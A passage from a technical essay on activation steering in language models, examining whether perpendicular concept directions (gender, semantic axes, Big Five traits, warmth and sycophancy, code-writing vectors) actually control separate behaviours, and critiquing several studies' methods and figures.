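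In one example, Gemma 3 4B continues a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", and steering is meant to switch the next verb to the third person. During the switch, ordinary steering gives probability to unrelated words such as *to*, while dual steering moves probability from *maintain* to *maintains*.

For a small step, the required change in the hidden state is proportional to Σₕ⁻¹w, where Σₕ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors weighted by the current probabilities. This is the earlier steering formula with a covariance that depends on the text. Suppose the first coordinate in our example has a variance of 4 after one text and 1 after another, while the second coordinate's variance is always 1. Gender and royalty are then perpendicular after the first text and have a cosine of 0.6 after the second.

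## Whether perpendicular directions control separate things

Researchers usually make concept directions perpendicular hoping to change one concept without changing the others. Whether this works depends on how a program uses the vectors, so researchers can find out only by experiment. They have tried it on word2vec and several language models, with conflicting results.

### Removing the gender direction

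Bolukbasi and colleagues made word vectors perpendicular to gender in order to remove stereotypes. For each word that should be neutral, such as *nurse*, they subtracted its projection onto the gender direction g and rescaled the remainder:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

They also adjusted pairs such as *he* and *she* so that both were equally far from every neutral word. Words that are gendered by definition, such as *queen* and *father*, kept their gender.

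They wanted the removal to weaken indirect associations too. *Receptionist* is much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they attributed 67% of its association with softball to gender. Before the removal, the five occupations nearest the softball end of a softball–football axis included *receptionist*, *registered nurse* and *waitress*. Afterwards, *infielder*, *major leaguer* and *investigator* replaced them, but *bookkeeper* stayed.

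Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information was left. They took the 500 neutral words that had leaned most towards *she* before the removal and the 500 that had leaned most towards *he*. A clustering program then sorted the new vectors into two groups by distance, with no information about gender. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and had it predict which way 4,000 others had leaned. They applied both tests to Bolukbasi's method and to a version of GloVe trained to confine gender to a few coordinates, which a user can then delete. A blog summary, also titled *lipstick on a pig*, gives these results:

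| | Before removal | Bolukbasi's method | Modified GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 85% |
| Classifier predicts the original leaning | 98% | 88% | 96% |

Random guessing would score 50%. After either removal, a word's gender association can still be predicted from its position relative to other words, though no longer from its own gender score.

Many weak differences can add up to this result. Suppose that, after we remove g, the two groups of words still differ by half a standard deviation along each of 25 other perpendicular directions. A classifier using any one of these directions would label only 60% of words correctly. If the noise along them is independent, a classifier using all 25 would label 89% correctly. Subtracting g leaves these differences unchanged because all 25 directions are perpendicular to g.

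The figures may overstate how much gender information remains. If many of the female-leaning words are about fashion and many of the male-leaning ones are about football, a program could separate them by topic rather than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept the associations within each of these topics. But a stereotype usually consists of such associations, and the tests show that a program can still tell which gender a word leans towards when its vector is perpendicular to the gender direction.

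### Side effects that follow the cosine

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, give evidence for removing overlap. They built 28 axes, such as *kind–cruel* and *foolish–wise*, in the token embeddings of three Gemma 3 models. For each axis, they scaled ten antonym differences to length 1 and averaged them. Many pairs of axes had cosines below 0.05, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3.

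They then moved single words along one axis and measured the effect on the others. For example, they took the token embedding of *winter*, added a vector 0.35 times as long pointing towards *beautiful*, and scaled the result back to the embedding's original length. They asked the model whether it associated winter more with *kind* or *cruel*, and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the change. They averaged the results over ten pairs of antonyms, using both orders of each pair.

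Making *winter* more beautiful also made it kinder. Across all pairs of axes, this side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. It was smaller but still clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern more weakly.

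A linear calculation predicts this side effect. When the cosine between two axes is 0.3, a push of 0.35 along one also moves the word by about 0.1 along the other. If the angle between the axes were the only cause, making them perpendicular would remove the side effect.

But Kozlowski and colleagues didn't steer with perpendicular versions of their axes, and another explanation fits the same data. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 people rated words on the same scales. The higher the cosine between two axes, the more people's ratings on those two scales tended to go together (a correlation of 0.76). The model may rate a beautiful winter as kind because people describe beautiful things as kind. If so, making the axes perpendicular wouldn't remove the side effect.

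When Kozlowski and colleagues removed the overlap by whitening the vectors, as Park and colleagues had proposed, the axes' correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap is part of the words' meaning. There is good reason to keep it when predicting ratings, because people's own ratings of beauty and kindness overlap. Keeping the overlap matters less for steering, where a direction that matches the ratings less well could still be the better control if it changed only one thing.

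### Five personality traits

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered models with perpendicular directions. They built directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from texts labelled high or low in each. In LLaMA-3-8B and Ministral-8B, they compared the original directions with five modified versions, made using Gram-Schmidt, symmetric orthogonalisation, a softened form of symmetric orthogonalisation, and two kinds of partial projection.

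The steered models answered a personality questionnaire in interview form, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores below are the rating when steering a trait up minus the rating when steering it down, so the largest possible score is 4. These are the results for LLaMA-3:

| Trait steered | Intended effect, original | Largest side effect, original | Intended effect, symmetric | Largest side effect, symmetric |
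|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The original openness direction's largest side effect was bigger than its intended effect. Making the directions perpendicular reduced the largest side effect only from 3.5 to 3.0. Averaged over the five traits, it fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in LLaMA-3 and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral.

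Even these reductions are uncertain. The scores come in steps of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth, which suggests that each averages only eight to ten answers. In LLaMA-3, the softened symmetric version's directions were also exactly perpendicular and should be almost the same as the full version's, but the two versions' scores differ by up to 0.25.

Some side effects should remain after symmetric orthogonalisation, because it makes the new directions perpendicular to one another but not to the other original directions. An appendix to the paper gives the new directions' "signal retention" as 0.83 to 0.94. If this is the cosine between each new direction and its original, then each original direction still has a typical cosine of 0.17 to 0.28 with the other four new ones. If the model responds to the original directions, steering along one new direction would therefore still affect the other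 traits.

Gram-Schmidt removes this remaining overlap for some pairs, and results in the appendix suggest that it separated the traits better than the symmetric method did. In LLaMA-3, the average size of the twenty side effects is 1.6 with Gram-Schmidt and 2.2 with the symmetric method, while the intended effects are about 3 with both. In Ministral, the averages are closer, at 1.6 and 1.7.

Bhandari and colleagues nevertheless rate Gram-Schmidt badly, because steering LLaMA-3 towards conscientiousness with it lowered conscientiousness by 3.0, and steering towards extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. They blame the order of the directions. But order can't reverse a direction. If u is what remains of v after the subtractions, then

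u · v = |u|² > 0

so u always points partly the same way as v. They computed the directions with a QR factorisation, which can return vectors with the opposite sign, and a reported signal retention of −1.00 fits an exact reversal. Multiplying the reversed vectors by −1 should fix the problem. Steering conscientiousness would then raise it by 3.0 and change openness, agreeableness and neuroticism by only 0.1 to 0.2, though it would still lower extraversion by 2.3.

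Fluency is harder to interpret. With the original openness direction, fluency scores were 5.0 when the text was steered up and 3.8 when it was steered down, compared with about 4.4 and 2.8 for the symmetric version. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonalisation removes something that fluent writing needs. But the original scores come from their earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, so another difference between the two studies could explain the drop. Fluency also fell about as much with a partial projection, even though it left cosines of up to 0.53.

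### Warmth without sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result in October 2026. They wanted Llama 2 7B Chat to be warm towards users without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with whatever a user says. They measured how often the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer to a question:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
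| Less sycophancy only | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth only | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, adding the original vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, adding in oblique coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting values in oblique coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The oblique coordinates raised warmth from 30% to 42% or 43% without changing sycophancy, but warmth was still well below the unsteered model's 61.5%.

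It isn't clear that the oblique coordinates caused the rise in warmth. Adding to one oblique coordinate adds a multiple of that concept's original vector, so the fourth and fifth rows should differ only in how much of each vector the program added, unless the code departs from the published formula. Different strengths might have raised warmth just as much without changing coordinates.

The second row is a better test of whether the coordinates separate the two concepts. Subtracting the sycophancy vector leaves the warmth coordinate unchanged, yet warmth fell by 35 percentage points, so warm behaviour in this model can change a great deal without any change in that coordinate.

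The method in the last row also steers differently. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every hidden state, but this method moves each hidden state to a chosen value, wherever it starts. A larger experiment on traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs included setting values with and without the new coordinates. The table gives averages for five pairs of traits with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87. The range is how far steering could move a trait's score, so higher is better. The spread is how much the score varied when the strength of the other trait changed, so lower is better.

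| | Adding | Setting | Setting in oblique coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, other trait steered down | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, other trait steered up | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Spread, measured trait set first | 1.51 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Spread, measured trait set second | 1.51 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement in range came from setting values. The new coordinates added nothing to the range when the other trait was steered down, and 0.47 when it was steered up. They also made the order irrelevant, but the average spread over the two orders was 0.83 with them and 0.67 without them.

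The directions for seeking wealth and favouring short-term rewards are almost perpendicular to begin with. Setting values cut the spread in the wealth score from 0.57 to 0.23, and using the new coordinates brought it to 0.22. For this pair, at least, nearly all the gain came from setting values.

Without the new coordinates, the order of the steps matters because setting the second trait also shifts the first, as in the earlier example with gender and royalty. If the directions have a cosine of c, the second step undoes a fraction c² of the first step's change, which is 76% when c is 0.87.

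The balance changes again when the models write freely. GPT-5-mini rated free-text answers from 0 to 10, and setting values without the new coordinates had almost no effect:

| Range of ratings | Adding | Setting | Setting in oblique coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other trait steered down | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Other trait steered up | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |

Here the method failed without the coordinates, and with them it worked only slightly better than ordinary steering. The undoing described above can't fully explain the failure, because it leaves 24% of the change even at a cosine of 0.87, the highest in this test.

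Results on other models are mixed. In Qwen3-8B, the combination had a larger range than ordinary steering when the other trait was steered down (0.69 against 0.54) and a smaller one when it was steered up (0.38 against 0.62). In Llama 3.1 8B, setting values alone scored 84.0% on truthfulness, compared with 78.5% in the new coordinates, and also did slightly better on toxicity and social bias.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

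In 2024, a researcher found more than 800 steering vectors that were all perpendicular to one another and all made a small language model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in computer code. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that had this effect when added to the hidden states at layer 8, then trained a second vector to produce similar hidden states at layer 16 while staying perpendicular to the first. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Most of the first 800 or so produced code, usually in Python, while most of those after about the 1,030th did not.

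Perpendicular inputs can produce the same output even in a linear calculation. For example, x + y equals 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Nonlinear layers allow many more such coincidences. If one unit in a later layer switches on when x passes a threshold and another when y does, and both units make code more likely, then two perpendicular vectors will have the same effect through different units. The eight layers between the added vector and the matched hidden states contain thousands of such units, as well as attention.

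A single hidden "code direction" that all the vectors partly share could explain this, but the explanation is strained. The squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so if 800 of them have the same cosine with the code direction, that cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.022, so random vectors only somewhat longer than these would often have as large a component along the code direction. If that component were enough to make the model write code, these random vectors would often do so too, which would be surprising.

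The new vectors were also unusually long, with lengths of around 20, and those that the researcher shortened to 7 stopped working. They may therefore push the model into states that it never reaches by itself. The researcher also trained them to imitate one another's effect, so their number is little evidence of how often two directions built from ordinary examples would do the same thing. But they do show that perpendicular vectors can control the same behaviour.

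### Reading a concept and changing it

We can state the problem more generally. Let B(h) measure how strongly a behaviour, say sycophancy, follows from a hidden state h. A small push t u changes it by approximately

t (u · ∇B)

where ∇B, the gradient, is the direction in which the behaviour increases fastest. The side effect disappears if u is perpendicular to ∇B. Gram-Schmidt instead makes u perpendicular to the sycophancy direction that we computed from examples, and this need not be the same direction. Suppose that the warmth direction is (1, 0), the sycophancy direction is (0, 1) and the gradient of sycophancy is (0.5, 1). The first two are perpendicular, yet each unit of warmth raises sycophancy by 0.5. The gradient can also vary from one hidden state to another, so a direction that has no side effect on one prompt may have one on the next.

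*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) measured this gap for mathematical concepts in two Qwen reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reading vector for a concept such as *ring* was the average hidden state on texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. The writing vector was the direction that most increased the output score of the concept's name, computed as a gradient averaged over ordinary texts.

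The reading and writing vectors were nearly perpendicular. For mathematical concepts, their median cosine was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one, about the same as for unrelated directions. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09. These cosines predicted the effects of steering. When Gangloff added an emotion's reading vector, the emotion's name typically ranked between 20th and 60th among the tokens whose probability rose most. For most mathematical concepts, the name ranked in the thousands or tens of thousands. Adding the writing vector instead typically put the name first.

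This supports the gradient account, at least for the probability of a name. It also means that one concept can have two perpendicular directions, one useful for detecting it and the other for producing it. Orthogonalising two concepts' reading vectors may not change the overlap that affects the text, which is between one concept's reading vector and the other's writing vector.

The angle between two directions can also change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions for the same two tones of voice could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Orthogonalising directions at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be perpendicular at later layers.

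Ghasemi and colleagues also tried a perpendicular correction while steering Llama-3.2-3B towards both empathy and sycophancy. They rotated hidden states towards one trait, then towards the other, and kept only the part of the second step that was perpendicular to the plane of the first rotation. GPT-4o-mini rated the results from 0 to 10:

| Method | Empathy | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.75 | 1.94 |
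| Perpendicular steps, empathy first | 7.56 | 2.00 |
| Perpendicular steps, sycophancy first | 7.25 | 2.00 |
| One joint rotation (ORBIT) | 8.75 | 3.44 |

The perpendicular steps raised empathy a little and did not change sycophancy, while a single rotation towards a combined target raised both. Ghasemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the joint rotation, but ORBIT can also add a push along each trait. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 2.43 without the push and 3.51 with it, so the push may account for much of ORBIT's lead.

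### Why the experiments disagree

A difference in push size could explain why Kozlowski's result differs from Bhandari's. A small push has roughly linear effects, so its side effect is roughly proportional to the cosine. Kozlowski and colleagues chose a strength that left the word's meaning intact. Bhandari's personality directions moved ratings by about 3 of a possible 4 points, close to the end of the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the judged side effect is 4 tanh(3c), where c is the overlap and tanh is a curve that levels off at 1. Cutting the overlap by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30, lowers the side effect only from 3.5 to 2.9. With a push ten times weaker, the same cut lowers it by a third, from 0.54 to 0.36. Bhandari and colleagues compared the schemes at only one strength, so we can't test this explanation with their data.

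The concepts also differ in how easily they can be separated. In Kozlowski's data, the largest component shared by the 28 axes runs from good to bad. In the personality results, steering LLaMA-3 towards openness similarly raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism. If "open" answers are also friendlier and calmer, a judge who rates them as more agreeable is correct, and any change to the vectors that removed the side effect would also change what openness looks like. Warmth and sycophancy are easier to tell apart in principle, because a person can disagree warmly. But Ogasawara and colleagues report that the very warm answer was longer than the very cold one in 79.5% of cases, so their warmth direction may partly be a direction for longer answers.

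The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion even within one study. In Ogasawara's experiments on Llama 2, setting values without new coordinates worked well on two-choice questions but had almost no effect in free text. Two-choice scores record small changes in probability that may never alter the written answer, while a judge rating free text may raise several scores at once because the tone is generally pleasant. For steering a chatbot, I would give more weight to the free-text results, which offer only modest support for changing the coordinates.

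Differences between models are harder to explain. The neuroticism direction had a strong effect in LLaMA-3, but in Ministral it moved neuroticism by only 0.7. After symmetric orthogonalisation, it moved neuroticism in Ministral by about 0.1 in the wrong direction. With an intended effect that weak, smaller side effects wouldn't mean better separation. Comparing schemes at equal intended effects, over several strengths, would avoid this problem. It would also show whether an improvement came from the new direction or from a better-chosen strength.
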